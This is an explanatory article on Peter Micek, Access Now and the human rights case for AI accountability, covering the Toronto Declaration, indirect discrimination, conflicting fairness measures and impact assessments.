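# Peter Micek and Access Now on AI accountability, discrimination and human rights impact assessment

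## Who Peter Micek is and the human rights law he works from

Peter Micek is an American lawyer and the general counsel of Access Now, an international organisation that campaigns for human rights in digital technology and helps civil society groups with security. Access Now argues that existing human rights law already covers artificial intelligence, and that governments should enforce that law instead of leaving companies to write their own codes of ethics. Micek's work on this mostly predates the current AI debate. Since 2013 he has pressed technology companies to make amends to the people they harm, and he presents Access Now's positions to the United Nations.

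Micek is General Counsel and UN Policy Manager at Access Now, according to the organisation's profile, *Peter Micek, Esq*. He works from New York. As general counsel, he manages legal risk to Access Now's operations and oversees its strategic litigation. At the UN, he works on spyware, censorship, internet shutdowns and digital identity schemes. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the UN Global Compact's 2024 speaker biography, *Peter Micek*, call the second job UN Advocacy Manager, which appears to be little more than a change of title. His role in 2019 is a more significant difference. SXSW's conference biography from that year, *Peter Micek*, describes him as leading Access Now's business and human rights team, whose task was to make telecoms and technology companies more open and accountable. Later biographies do not mention that role.

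He also teaches internet governance at Columbia University as a part-time lecturer, according to Columbia SIPA's *Peter Micek*. Before joining Access Now, he worked for five years in youth and ethnic media in San Francisco, earned a law degree there, and, as a student, defended journalists in freedom of information cases. According to Columbia, he also called on US federal authorities to investigate Sandvine, which makes equipment for inspecting internet traffic, and its owner, Francisco Partners, and doubted whether Sandvine's business ethics committee was effective.

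Micek has kept returning to the subject of redress for harm. In April 2013, in *Kiobel*, the US Supreme Court ruled against Nigerian plaintiffs who had tried to sue oil companies in American courts over abuses in Nigeria. A post on Micek's Access Now profile described the decision as a missed opportunity for corporate accountability. On 24 June 2013, the organisation (then called Access) launched *Forgotten Pillar: The Telco Remedy Plan* in Washington. Micek co-wrote the plan, which told phone and internet companies how to put right the harm they do to their users.

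### What he has written and said about AI

People other than Micek wrote most of Access Now's work on AI. Its best-known text is the Toronto Declaration, a statement on equality and non-discrimination in machine learning. Access Now's *The Toronto Declaration* (2018) dates the launch to 16 May 2018, at the organisation's RightsCon conference. Amnesty International and Access Now's *Authors* does not list Micek among the lead drafters, steering committee or editors. It names five lead drafters: Anna Bacciarelli and Joe Westby of Amnesty, and Fanny Hidvegi, Estelle Massé and Drew Mitnick of Access Now. It also names a steering committee of seven and the 32 people, including staff of Facebook, Human Rights Watch and the UN human rights office, who edited the text together the day before the launch.

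Other Access Now work on AI and human rights is also credited to other people or to the organisation itself. *Human Rights in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, its long report on the subject, lists Lindsey Andersen as lead author. When the UN expert on racism asked for evidence about new technologies, Access Now (2019) replied in its own name. Micek's colleague Laura O'Brien delivered Access Now's *Oral Statement* (2025) to a UN consultation on AI governance, and the page lists Micek as a press contact. Franco Giandana Gigena delivered Access Now's *Oral Statement* (2026) in Geneva on 7 July 2026.

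The AI document most closely linked to Micek is Access Now's February 2025 written submission to the UN on a proposed scientific panel and global dialogue on AI. Access Now lists it on his profile, which suggests he contributed to it, though not how much. Of the twenty items listed there from September 2022 to February 2025, it is the only one with AI in its title. The rest concern sanctions, shutdowns, encryption, satellite internet and the UN cybercrime treaty.

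Micek has rarely made statements on AI himself, and the one substantial example is a speech about security and weapons. He delivered Access Now's *2025 Statement on cybersecurity, peace, and human security* to the General Assembly's disarmament committee. (The document is dated 17 October 2024, but it refers to an agreement of July 2025, so the speech must be from 2025.) Micek told the delegates that civil society had asked for enforceable legal instruments grounded in human rights, but that the money and energy had gone to "AI hype" and defence technology instead. He put investment in defence start-ups at $155 billion for 2021 to 2024, up from $58 billion in the previous four years. These figures cover all defence technology, so they are weaker evidence about AI than their place in the speech implies. He complained that discussions of AI governance too often leave out the military use of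 commercial technology, and he asked the committee to monitor such tools and protect civilians from them.

Micek has spoken about discrimination only in more general terms. In June 2021, in a comment that was not about AI, he welcomed a joint statement by UN experts. He said it condemned abuses that were speeding up "digital inequalities and discrimination against users most at risk", as quoted in the Human Rights Defenders blog's *Joint statement by U.N. rapporteurs emphasizes digital rights as "top priority"* (2021).

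Access Now's AI policy should not be read as Micek's personal doctrine. The fullest recent version, the 2024 paper *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance*, has no named author. It describes the Toronto Declaration as intended to answer the "toothless" ethics guidelines that came out of the AI boom of 2018. It also criticizes the many gaps in the new laws: the EU's AI Act exempts police and migration authorities from transparency duties, and two General Assembly resolutions on AI cover only the non-military domain. Micek made much the same point about the military gap in his speech.

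The essay also dismisses long-term dangers from AI as "science fiction risks that will never materialize". Access Now offers no argument for that forecast, but its case does not depend on it. The treaties already include a right to life, so a state's duty to protect people from a company's biased software also covers lethal software.

### Treaties bind states, and companies have a responsibility

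Human rights treaties bind the states that join them. The two broadest are the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which covers rights such as privacy, expression and equality before the law, and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which covers work, health and education. Companies cannot join either treaty, which leaves a gap because they build most AI systems. The United Nations tried to narrow this gap in 2011, when its Human Rights Council unanimously endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights.

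These 31 principles fall into three groups, which lawyers call pillars. States have a duty to protect people against abuse by businesses, and companies have a responsibility to respect human rights. Both must give people whose rights a business has violated access to a remedy, either through the courts or through a grievance mechanism, where people can complain and get an answer outside the courts.

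The first pillar restates states' existing legal obligations. According to the commentary in Shift's online edition of the *UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, a state is not automatically responsible for what a private firm does. It breaches its obligations when the firm's abuse is attributable to it, or when it fails to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress the abuse. If a welfare ministry runs software that wrongly cuts people off from income, the state is responsible for its own act. When a private lender runs such software, the state's responsibility depends on whether it had suitable laws and enforced them. Handing the welfare system to a contractor does not free the state from its obligations, because it keeps them when it privatises a service.

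The second pillar has less legal force but a broader scope. The Guiding Principles create no new obligations under international law, and the commentary separates companies' responsibility from legal liability, which national law mostly defines. But the responsibility applies to every company, whatever its size, even where the local government ignores human rights. It covers omissions as well as acts, and it extends to harm that comes through business partners, so an employer and the firm that sold it software cannot escape responsibility by blaming each other. Companies also cannot offset violations with good works. An AI developer that funds schools still has to deal with the harm its product does.

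Access Now's position is somewhat awkward, because it attacks voluntary ethics codes as toothless yet, in the same essay, asks companies to follow the Guiding Principles, which no court enforces as such. But unlike an ethics code, which a company writes and can rewrite, the Guiding Principles take their content from treaties that the company did not draft and cannot amend. A legislature can also turn the responsibility they set out into a statute. Until one does, a company that ignores it risks little beyond its reputation, unless another law applies.

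This is harder across borders because, according to the commentary, international human rights law does not generally require states to regulate what their companies do abroad, though it usually allows them to. If a Californian company's system treats someone in Nairobi unfairly, that person therefore depends on Kenyan law and on whatever California or the US federal government chooses to offer. *Kiobel* had narrowed one American route to remedy shortly before Micek's remedy plan appeared. Micek called remedy the forgotten pillar, and in November 2014 he and Javier Pallero, writing about a UN privacy resolution, described it as a "too-often ignored pillar of rights frameworks", in a passage preserved on the Human Rights Defenders blog.

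The Guiding Principles have since become a standard reference in UN texts on AI. On 6 October 2026 the Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15 without a vote, its first detailed resolution on AI alone. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany reports that the resolution cites the Guiding Principles, affirms that international law applies to the design and use of AI, and calls for due diligence and impact assessment. He welcomes the resolution but finds that it falls short in several ways. Like the Guiding Principles, a Council resolution does not bind states as a treaty does.

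### Due diligence and impact assessment

Human rights impact assessment and human rights due diligence are different things, and much of the argument about AI accountability depends on the difference. People often use the two terms as if they meant the same thing. Even Access Now grouped them together in its 2025 oral statement, when it asked for "human rights impact and human rights due diligence assessments".

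Human rights due diligence is a continuing process. Digital Watch's *Embedding Human Rights in AI Standards* reports that Peggy Hicks of the UN human rights office described it in four steps: identifying the risks, building the findings into development, tracking whether the measures work, and communicating how the organisation is dealing with its impacts. A human rights impact assessment studies how one system or project affects people's rights. It carries out the first step and informs the others.

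Suppose an employer wants software that ranks job applications. In an impact assessment, it would find out which applicants the software tends to rank low, ask disabled applicants and parents returning to work what problems they foresee, and record what it learned. Due diligence includes that assessment, but the employer also acts on the findings. A manager with the authority to do so changes the software or declines to buy it. Six months later, after the supplier has updated the model, somebody checks the results again. The employer tells applicants what it found and what it did. If it stops after the assessment, it can truthfully say it has assessed the impact on human rights, but the assessment alone won't change the applicants' rankings.

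### Why nobody has to mean it

The UN's definition of discrimination took shape in the 1965 convention against racial discrimination. In 1989 the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant on civil and political rights, adopted a general version in its General Comment 18. It defines discrimination as "any distinction, exclusion, restriction or preference" based on a ground such as race, sex, language, religion, social origin or other status that has the "purpose or effect" of nullifying or impairing people's equal enjoyment of their rights.

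The word "or" matters because a ban on discriminatory purpose alone would catch a manager who tells a programmer to reject women, but would miss most of what goes wrong with machine learning, where a system picks up patterns from old records without anyone telling it to disfavour a group. For example, 1,000 men and 1,000 women might apply for jobs through the ranking software, which passes 200 of the men and 100 of the women to interview. The developers left sex out of the data, but the software learned from past hiring that people with career gaps were seldom hired, and more women than men have such gaps. No one at the company had a discriminatory purpose, yet the effect is that women are half as likely as men to get an interview. Lawyers call this indirect discrimination, where a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage.

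An unequal effect must also be unjustified to count as discrimination. Under General Comment 18, a difference in treatment is lawful if the criteria are reasonable and objective and the aim is legitimate, so the unequal figures are a reason to investigate but not proof of discrimination. The employer may try to show that a career gap predicts how well people do the work. Showing only that earlier managers disliked such gaps would explain where the bias came from without justifying it.

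Discrimination is also hard to prove. In *Althammer v. Austria* (2003), pensioners complained to the Human Rights Committee that their former employer had abolished a household benefit and raised child benefits, which few retired people could claim. The Committee agreed that an apparently neutral measure can discriminate without any intent. But the pensioners lost because they had not shown that the change affected them disproportionately; it also hurt working employees who had no children of the right age. The pensioners at least knew the rule and could see whom it affected. A woman whom the ranking software turns down sees only her own result, while the employer or its supplier holds the other 1,999.

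## What the Toronto Declaration asks of governments and companies

The Toronto Declaration covers machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. It asks whoever builds, buys or runs such a system to look for discrimination and publish what they find. A rejected applicant can't show that software treats women worse than men if only the employer has the figures.

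The editing session for the Toronto Declaration took place on 15 May 2018, the day before its launch at RightsCon, in the Toronto offices of Element AI, a Canadian AI company. Amnesty International and Access Now list participants from Element AI and Canada's foreign ministry. Human Rights Watch and the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, endorsed the declaration at once, and Access Now invited companies and governments to do the same. In April 2024 the list of endorsers named 24 civil society groups (including the two that wrote the declaration), three university centres and six individuals, but none under the heading for the technology sector. The only entry resembling a state was the Munich embassy of Užupis, a neighbourhood of Vilnius that declared itself a republic.

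The Toronto Declaration changed after its launch. An earlier version by Access Now and Amnesty has 56 paragraphs, while the final text, *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*, has 59. Most of the changes made it stricter. In the earlier version, companies facing a risk they could not reduce "should consider not deploying" the system; in the final text, they "should not deploy" it. One change made it less strict. The closing appeal now asks governments and companies to avoid discrimination "where possible". Paragraph numbers below refer to the final text.

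### The duties of governments

Paragraphs 22 to 41 cover states as users of machine learning and as regulators of companies. A state must "refrain altogether" from using tools that discriminate or lead to discriminatory outcomes.

Under the Toronto Declaration, a welfare ministry that wants software to pick out benefit claims for fraud investigation must look into the risk of discrimination before it buys the software and for as long as it uses it. It could run the software on old claims to see whom it flags, and hold a trial before anyone's payments depend on it. The declaration also asks that people from the affected groups help design, test and review the system "with decision-making power", which goes well beyond consultation. Once the software is in use, the ministry should audit it for feedback loops. If investigators check only flagged claims, they will find fraud only among those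 claims, and the new records will seem to confirm the software's choices.

Paragraph 31 of the Toronto Declaration makes investigation a "must" but lists impact assessments among the things the investigation "may include". A ministry could therefore argue that it had complied by some other method. Access Now, which helped write the declaration, later made firmer demands for impact assessments.

Under paragraph 32, the ministry should tell the public where it uses machine learning, explain clearly how the system reaches decisions, and document what it has done to find and reduce discrimination. It should also disclose the system's known limitations, such as the kinds of cases where it tends to fail, and let independent experts examine the system.

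The Toronto Declaration says states should avoid "black box" systems, which they cannot hold to meaningful standards of accountability and transparency, and should not use them at all in high-risk contexts. It does not define high risk, but mentions criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and housing as areas where the risk may be high. It also does not specify how much explanation is enough. An auditor can count the people a system flags without knowing why it flagged any one of them. A government could use a large neural network if such a count is enough, but would probably have to buy something simpler if every decision needs an intelligible reason. The declaration asks for "explainability and intelligibility", which suggests the stricter reading, and that would exclude much of the machine learning that governments have since wanted to buy.

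The Toronto Declaration also asks states to train the officials who buy and use these systems, set up independent oversight (by judges where necessary), and require suppliers to carry out human rights due diligence and report on it publicly. Finally, it asks states to regulate private use of machine learning wherever it risks discrimination. This duty matters most to the rejected job applicant, since a private employer made the decision about her.

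### Three steps for companies

Paragraphs 42 to 51 apply the UN Guiding Principles to machine learning, and divide due diligence into three steps.

A company should first identify potential discrimination, including indirect discrimination. It should look for common causes, such as unrepresentative data or records that reflect past bias, and consult affected groups and independent experts. The supplier of the job-ranking software, for example, should notice that career gaps count against women before it sells the product.

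Under the Toronto Declaration, companies should next prevent or reduce the harm and track whether their measures work. Developers should correct both the model and its effects, consider the risk of discrimination when choosing training data, and submit systems with a significant risk of abuse to outside auditors. They should keep checking systems after release, because a system that passed its tests may behave differently with new users.

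Under paragraph 48, a company should not deploy a system "in that context" if the risk is too high or impossible to mitigate. For example, a supplier might have to withdraw its ranking tool from hiring while still selling the underlying model for sorting invoices. This is the Declaration's most demanding rule for companies, because due diligence can require them to give up a sale. It is also easy to evade, because the Declaration sets no threshold for "too high" and does not specify who makes the assessment. In most cases, it will be the company that stands to lose the sale.

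The UN General Assembly has since adopted similar language. Access Now's *AI Action Summit*, a response to the Paris AI summit of February 2025, quotes Assembly resolutions against AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so Access Now overstates their force when it describes them as prohibiting such systems.

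The third step is for companies to publish the risks they found, how they looked for them and what they did about them. This may include specific instances of discrimination, and technical specifications with samples of the training data. Samples of hiring records, however, contain personal information, and the Declaration asks for extra protection of sensitive data. A company that publishes an instance of its own discrimination also gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it, so its lawyers will usually advise against publishing unless a law requires it.

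### The case for law

In *Human rights and AI*, the Toronto Declaration's organisers argue against relying on ethics. They accept that ethical principles are necessary and complement human rights, but object that such principles are not "universal, measurable or enforceable". Two companies can promise fairness and mean different things by it, and someone treated unfairly by either company can't enforce the promise in court.

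In 2018 Google staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and management decided not to renew it. That June the company published AI principles listing applications it would not pursue: weapons, surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", and technologies whose purpose contravenes human rights. It added that "this list may evolve". The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 analysed the principles in *Google* and called the wording vague and the provisions on accountability insufficient.

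Google removed the list on 4 February 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025). In its blog post *Responsible AI*, the company argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that governments and standards bodies had published their own frameworks, and that democracies should lead in a global competition. Google still promises to stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and says it will assess whether benefits substantially outweigh risks. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) calls the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless". That is a bit strong, but Google used to exclude certain uses in advance, and now it judges them itself, case by case.

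Human Rights Watch argues in *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) that Google's reversal shows why voluntary guidelines cannot replace enforceable law. Google did not break its commitment, because it had reserved the right to change the list. A legislature can also repeal a law, but only by a vote, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has no withdrawal clause.

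Access Now had already left another voluntary project, the Partnership on AI, a consortium that large technology companies founded in 2016 to work out good practice. When it joined, Access Now said that ethical principles "can only be a first step" and needed binding safeguards to back them. It resigned about a year later, on 13 October 2020, telling the Partnership's leaders in a letter that it had not found that the body "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and saw no prospect of the Partnership supporting one.

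The Partnership's director, Terah Lyons, replied that its programmes were only two years old and that changing an industry takes time, according to VentureBeat (2020). She pointed to Facebook and Microsoft's participation in a contest to detect deepfakes. She also said that work on fairness had influenced how companies dealt with the problem internally, but she declined to name the companies, so outsiders can't check the claim. Because the Partnership works by consensus and its members included Amazon and Microsoft, which sold facial recognition, it was never likely to call for a ban. Access Now's resignation is good evidence that such a body can't impose limits its members oppose, but weaker evidence that the Partnership changed nothing, since Access Now is one former member and wanted something quite specific.

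### The case for voluntary principles

Companies can write and revise their own rules much faster than legislatures can. Google published its Frontier Safety Framework, a procedure for managing risks from its most capable models, in 2024, and by February 2025 had added measures against a system that deliberately undermines human control. The Toronto Declaration, written in 2018 about discrimination, does not address that danger.

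Companies also know technical details that drafters of treaties and statutes do not, and even the campaigners rely on that knowledge. The Toronto Declaration's *Supporting material* includes Microsoft's *Datasheets for Datasets*, a way of documenting the data that goes into a model, among its useful resources. The Declaration asks companies to disclose the sources of their training data, and Microsoft's staff worked out what such a disclosure might look like.

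Employees' consent matters too, because engineers and managers have to carry out whatever rules exist. Human Rights Watch concedes that Google's workers could at least cite the old principles when they objected to a project. Internal review may also have stopped a project after Google dropped its pledge. In February 2026 the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, though no law required it to. Google said it lacked resources, but records reviewed by Bloomberg attribute the decision to an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*.

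Some company lawyers and policy staff draw a different conclusion from the Declaration's premise that existing law already applies to AI. IT Business' *Machine learning systems that discriminate violate human rights, Toronto-based declaration says* quotes Microsoft's deputy general counsel, Steve Crown, who at the launch called the document a "hugely important step" but opposed "pre-emptive regulation". Google's head of human rights, Alexandria Walden, made a similar case to the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). (The transcript is dated January 2025, but the hearing must have been in 2026, because Walden refers to the revised principles as last year's.) Walden said that anything illegal without AI is illegal with it, so lawmakers should check for gaps before adding new rules, and leave oversight of tax advice or legal work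 to the regulators of those fields.

This is a sensible way to avoid duplication, but it depends on existing law covering the problem. Baroness Kennedy, a member of the committee, described a police force that had relied on an AI-generated account of a football match that never took place, and asked whom the victim of such an error should sue. Walden talked about watermarks, on-screen warnings and links to sources, which may prevent some mistakes but don't establish who is liable.

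The case for company principles is stronger where the law is permissive. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Under the contract, the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts quoted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. The law is therefore the only real limit, and the experts said it lets US agencies buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which in practice can amount to mass surveillance. Google also can't see what the military does with its models on those networks, so it could not carry out the monitoring called for in paragraph 49 of the Declaration.

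Anthropic, another AI developer, refused those terms. The Pentagon then designated it a "supply chain risk" and told defence contractors to stop using its products. Nolan reports that Anthropic challenged the designation in court. A company can therefore set a limit that the law does not, but a government that objects can cost the company money.

Voluntary principles are still not a good substitute for law. They are useful for working out methods, and for going further than the law when a company is willing to pay for it. But they give little protection once the company's interests change, which is when the people affected need it most. The Google contract also shows that a call for "law" is too broad. The EU's AI Act excludes military uses, so even Europe's most detailed AI statute would not have replaced Google's pledge on weapons. Access Now's argument needs domestic law that carries out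 what the human rights treaties require.

### Does the Declaration bind anyone?

The Declaration is not legally binding. Two campaigning organisations published it, no parliament or treaty body has adopted it, and a company breaks no law by ignoring it. Access Now (2018) nevertheless described it in its launch release as providing a global ethics framework "that is legally binding", while IT Business correctly reported the same day that it was non-binding.

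The drafters can reasonably reply that the duties existed before the Declaration. Dinah PoKempner, then general counsel of Human Rights Watch, said at the launch that much of its language on discrimination came from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. "It's not as though we just invented something," she said. If a welfare ministry's software discriminates by race, a claimant can rely on article 26 of the covenant, where national law allows it, without needing the Declaration.

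That reply covers the prohibition on discrimination by states but not most of the practical instructions. No treaty bans black box systems in welfare offices or requires anyone to publish samples of training data. These instructions are the drafters' views about what the general duty requires in practice, and a government can dispute them. The part on companies is even further from binding law, since it rests on the non-binding Guiding Principles. The release attributed to the whole document a legal force that only the treaties behind it have.

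Governments have come to accept the Declaration's general premise without signing it. In June 2025 members of the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of states that promotes internet freedom, issued the *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025), which ties the benefits of AI to compliance with international human rights law. The Human Rights Council's resolution of October 2026 went into more detail. Neither is binding, but both make it harder for a government to claim that human rights law does not apply to software.

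### Which measure of fairness?

Another objection is that the Toronto Declaration calls on governments and companies to prevent discriminatory outcomes but doesn't specify how to measure them, and reasonable measures can conflict. This objection would remain even if every state made the Declaration law.

The Declaration cites *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into software that some US courts used to predict reoffending. A hypothetical tool of this kind assesses two groups of 1,000 defendants each, and 500 people in group A and 200 in group B go on to reoffend.

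| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders whom the tool flags | 300 of 500 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Flags that turn out to be right | 300 of 500 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Non-reoffenders whom the tool wrongly flags | 200 of 500 (40%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |

The developer can correctly say that the tool is fair because it catches the same share of reoffenders in both groups and its flags are equally reliable for both. A member of group A who would never have reoffended can also correctly object that non-reoffenders in his group are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as those in group B.

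Better programming can't remove the conflict so long as the tool makes some mistakes of this kind. If it catches 60% of reoffenders and 60% of its flags are right, then the number of wrong flags is always 0.4 times the number of reoffenders. The share of innocent people it flags is therefore:

0.4 × (reoffenders ÷ non-reoffenders)

That gives 0.4 × 500/500, or 40%, in group A, and 0.4 × 200/800, or 10%, in group B. The two figures can match only if the groups reoffend at the same rate.

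Suppose the court insists on a 10% rate of wrong flags in both groups, and the developer somehow achieves it while still catching 60% of reoffenders. In group A, the tool makes 300 right flags and 50 wrong ones, so 86% of its flags are right. In group B, 60% of flags are still right. A judge who treats every flag alike would be too harsh on group B. The court could instead keep the current tool and set a stricter cut-off for group A, but it would then miss more of that group's reoffenders.

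The drafters could reply that a general standard shouldn't choose one measure for every use. PoKempner said at the launch that the document was "not a recipe for every situation and every application". The right choice depends on what a flag does. If it keeps someone in jail, wrongly flagging innocent people is the most serious error, and the gap between 40% and 10% needs a very good justification. If it leads to an offer of drug treatment, missing people who need help may be worse. The Declaration sets out a process for making the choice, in which affected people take part, the authority publishes its findings, and outsiders can examine the system. It also tells states to question their "markers of success". If the court's records count arrests as reoffending, and the police patrol group A's neighbourhoods more heavily, the figure of 500 partly measures policing.

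This answer is reasonable for a text that has to cover hiring, welfare and courts, but it leaves developers a lot of discretion. A company can pick whichever measure its product passes and cite the Declaration in support, even though a critic could cite the same paragraphs against it. The organisers' complaint that ethical principles are not measurable applies to this part of the Declaration too. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring developers to publish all three rates for each group and justify the one they chose.

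A court that refuses to use the tool still has this problem. A judge who predicts reoffending without software, and who is equally accurate about both groups in the developer's sense, will also wrongly suspect innocent members of group A more often, though probably nobody will have counted the errors.

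## Whether impact assessments hold AI makers to account

Someone has to count a system's errors before anyone can argue about them, and Access Now wants the law to require that work through human rights impact assessments. It published its fullest argument for this in October 2022, in a report it commissioned from two outside researchers, Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, and Philip Dawson, a former Harvard fellow.

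### What a human rights assessment adds

Nonnecke and Dawson (2022), in *Human rights impact assessments for AI*, begin with the algorithmic impact assessments that governments and companies were already adopting. In these, an assessor examines the software by looking for bias in the training data and checking whether anyone can explain the results, then recommends technical changes. A human rights assessment starts instead from the people affected and the place where the system will run.

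If a police force wants facial recognition cameras, an algorithmic assessment might find that the software misidentifies too many people, and the supplier would then improve it. A human rights assessor would also ask whether the cameras will keep people away from demonstrations, whether the country's courts can restrain the police, and how the force has treated protesters before. Improving the software wouldn't address these concerns. Nonnecke and Dawson warn that a narrow technical assessment can miss such effects and create a false sense of diligence.

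Like the Toronto Declaration's organisers, they find human rights law better defined than the sets of AI principles, which numbered at least 170 by 2021. But human rights law doesn't specify which of several conflicting error rates a developer should equalise.

### Where existing schemes fall short

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making makes federal departments complete a questionnaire before they develop software that will make decisions in public services. The answers produce an impact score, and a higher score sensibly brings stricter duties, such as outside peer review, human involvement in the decision and a meaningful explanation to the person affected. But Nonnecke and Dawson found that departments had completed and published few assessments since the rules took effect in 2020, and that critics blamed the government for not enforcing the rules. Departments also score their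 own systems, which tempts them to rate the risk as low.

The EU's data protection law already required a different kind of assessment, for risky uses of personal data. Nonnecke and Dawson identify several gaps in it. It doesn't cover an AI system that controls a power grid without using personal data, though such a system could harm thousands of people. It also focuses on individuals and may overlook harm to a whole community. Practice varies between countries, and organisations don't have to publish the results.

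The timing of an assessment also matters. Facebook commissioned a human rights assessment of its role in the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar only afterwards. Because Facebook published the assessment in 2018, scholars could later criticise it for missing the most serious harms of the company's AI tools. In Toronto, Sidewalk Labs, an affiliate of Google's parent company, Alphabet, planned a "smart city" district, and assessors examined more than 50 proposed technologies before anyone had approved the project. Nonnecke and Dawson credit the exercise with speeding up work on the project's human rights safeguards. The developers eventually abandoned the district, but the final assessment never became public, so it is hard to know how much it influenced them.

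Most of the report's seven recommendations concern who does the checking:

- Laws that make large platforms assess risks should cover human rights, and platforms should disclose what they did about the risks.
- Independent assessors and auditors should include people with human rights expertise.
- Governments should help such experts take part in writing technical standards, for example by paying their travel costs.
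- Companies may assess themselves, but monitoring after release should trigger an independent audit in certain cases, and affected people should be able to prompt an investigation.

The other three recommendations are for standards that address human rights explicitly, a model method that connects technical performance to effects on people, and public research money for tools such as bias detection. The complaint route is the most valuable proposal because it doesn't rely on a company to notice its own failings, though people can only use it if they know that software judged them.

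Access Now later proposed a different assessor, the UN's planned scientific panel on AI. In a submission of 20 February, it asked that the panel "conduct human rights due diligence and impact assessments" and consult the UN human rights office on them (Access Now, 2025). It also wanted the panel to publish at least two reports a year and make no policy recommendations.

The General Assembly accepted only part of this when it established the panel in August 2025. The 40 members synthesise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in an annual report that informs policy without prescribing it. They have no mandate to assess particular products. Access Now's proposal was unrealistic on this point, because due diligence includes acting on the findings, and a panel of scientists does not run the projects that would have to change. The panel would also have needed access to companies'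 systems, which the submission did not ask for.

### Assess everything, assess the risky uses, or ban

The European Commission chose a risk-based approach for the AI Act, which it proposed in April 2021. The law would ban a few uses of AI, set heavy requirements for a list of high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and set few requirements for the rest.

The best argument for requiring assessments only for high-risk systems is that regulators can check only a limited number carefully. Suppose a regulator can examine 100 assessments a year. If every developer has to file one, including makers of spam filters and photo editors, and 10,000 arrive, the regulator can read 1% of them. If the law covers only 500 systems in areas such as policing and welfare, the regulator can read 20%. Supporters of this approach wanted high-risk AI to be "the exception rather than the rule", a phrase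 Access Now quoted to disagree with it. Even Nonnecke and Dawson accept that full assessments with fieldwork cost too much for small projects, and suggest lighter versions.

Access Now's *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks* made the opposing case in February 2021. It called for a mandatory assessment of "all applications in all domains", in which the developer would have to show that a system does not violate human rights. Independent experts and regulators would do the assessing, both before release and regularly afterwards. (The report that Access Now commissioned the following year was milder, since it let companies assess themselves in most cases.)

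Access Now's main worry was that dangerous systems would be classed as low-risk. Its example was software that guesses people's gender from their faces, which many people considered trivial but which systematically misgenders trans people. A fixed list of high-risk areas can also leave out dangerous systems. In November 2021, 115 organisations signed a statement on the draft Act. Access Now helped to write the statement, according to Statewatch's *Artificial Intelligence Act must put human rights first*. In the text published by Amnesty International (2021), the signatories objected that the Commission could add new high-risk systems only within eight existing areas, so it could not add harmful uses outside them.

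Access Now also argued that rights "cannot be put in a balance with companies' interests". It is right about profits, but the claim is too sweeping because human rights law lets states limit privacy and expression for legitimate aims if the limits are necessary and proportionate. An assessor therefore often has to weigh rights against other aims. Access Now itself accepted that some form of risk assessment could follow the human rights assessment and determine its consequences, so the practical disagreement is smaller than its claim suggests. Both sides would sort systems by how dangerous they are, but Access Now would require every developer to do a human rights assessment first.

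A more radical alternative is to ban uses where the harm comes from the system working as intended. If cameras recognise every face in a public square without error, the police can track everyone who crosses it, so greater accuracy makes the surveillance worse. Assessing such a system could do damage, because the assessment's list of safeguards would make the project look respectable. A ban also spares the regulator from arguing about whether each operator's safeguards are good enough.

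Access Now takes this view of remote biometric identification, automated gender detection and some other forms of behavioural prediction. With 61 other European groups, it asked the Commission for "red lines", most urgently against biometric mass surveillance. Speaking for Access Now at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, Franco Giandana Gigena went further, calling for a halt to the development and use of AI tools "facilitating violations" of human rights law and the laws of war. He also called for binding rules for digital surveillance, but did not ask for impact assessments.

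Bans don't remove the need for assessment, however. Someone has to establish that a tool facilitates violations before a government can halt it, especially if it is a general tool such as translation software. Legislators also tend to write exceptions. The AI Act prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places, but allows it for purposes such as finding abducted people or preventing a terrorist attack, provided the police first complete a fundamental rights impact assessment. A ban works best where the purpose is the problem, while assessment is better suited to systems like the job-ranking software, which might be fair or unfair depending on how the employer builds and uses it.

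### Google's unpublished assessment

It is harder to establish whether assessments change what companies do. Nonnecke and Dawson rely on individual cases. A stronger test would compare what companies changed in a group of assessed projects with what they changed in similar, unassessed ones. Two later disputes at least show what happens when a company commissions an assessment and keeps it private.

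In December 2020 Google announced an agreement with the state oil company Saudi Aramco to open a cloud region in Saudi Arabia, a cluster of data centres where other organisations can buy storage and computing. On 26 January 2021 Access Now and a Canadian legal clinic asked Google what due diligence it had done. They feared the Saudi government would use the data to find and punish critics. The dispute was mainly about access to stored data, not an AI model, but it is a test of the same procedure.

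Google answered that "an independent human rights assessment was conducted" and that it had taken steps to address the matters raised. It did not say what those steps were or whether the assessors had consulted people who might be affected, according to Access Now's *Saudi’s human rights track record says it all*. That May, 39 organisations and individuals called on Google to halt the project until it could explain how it would reduce the risks, Human Rights Watch's *Google Should Halt Cloud Region* (2021) reported.

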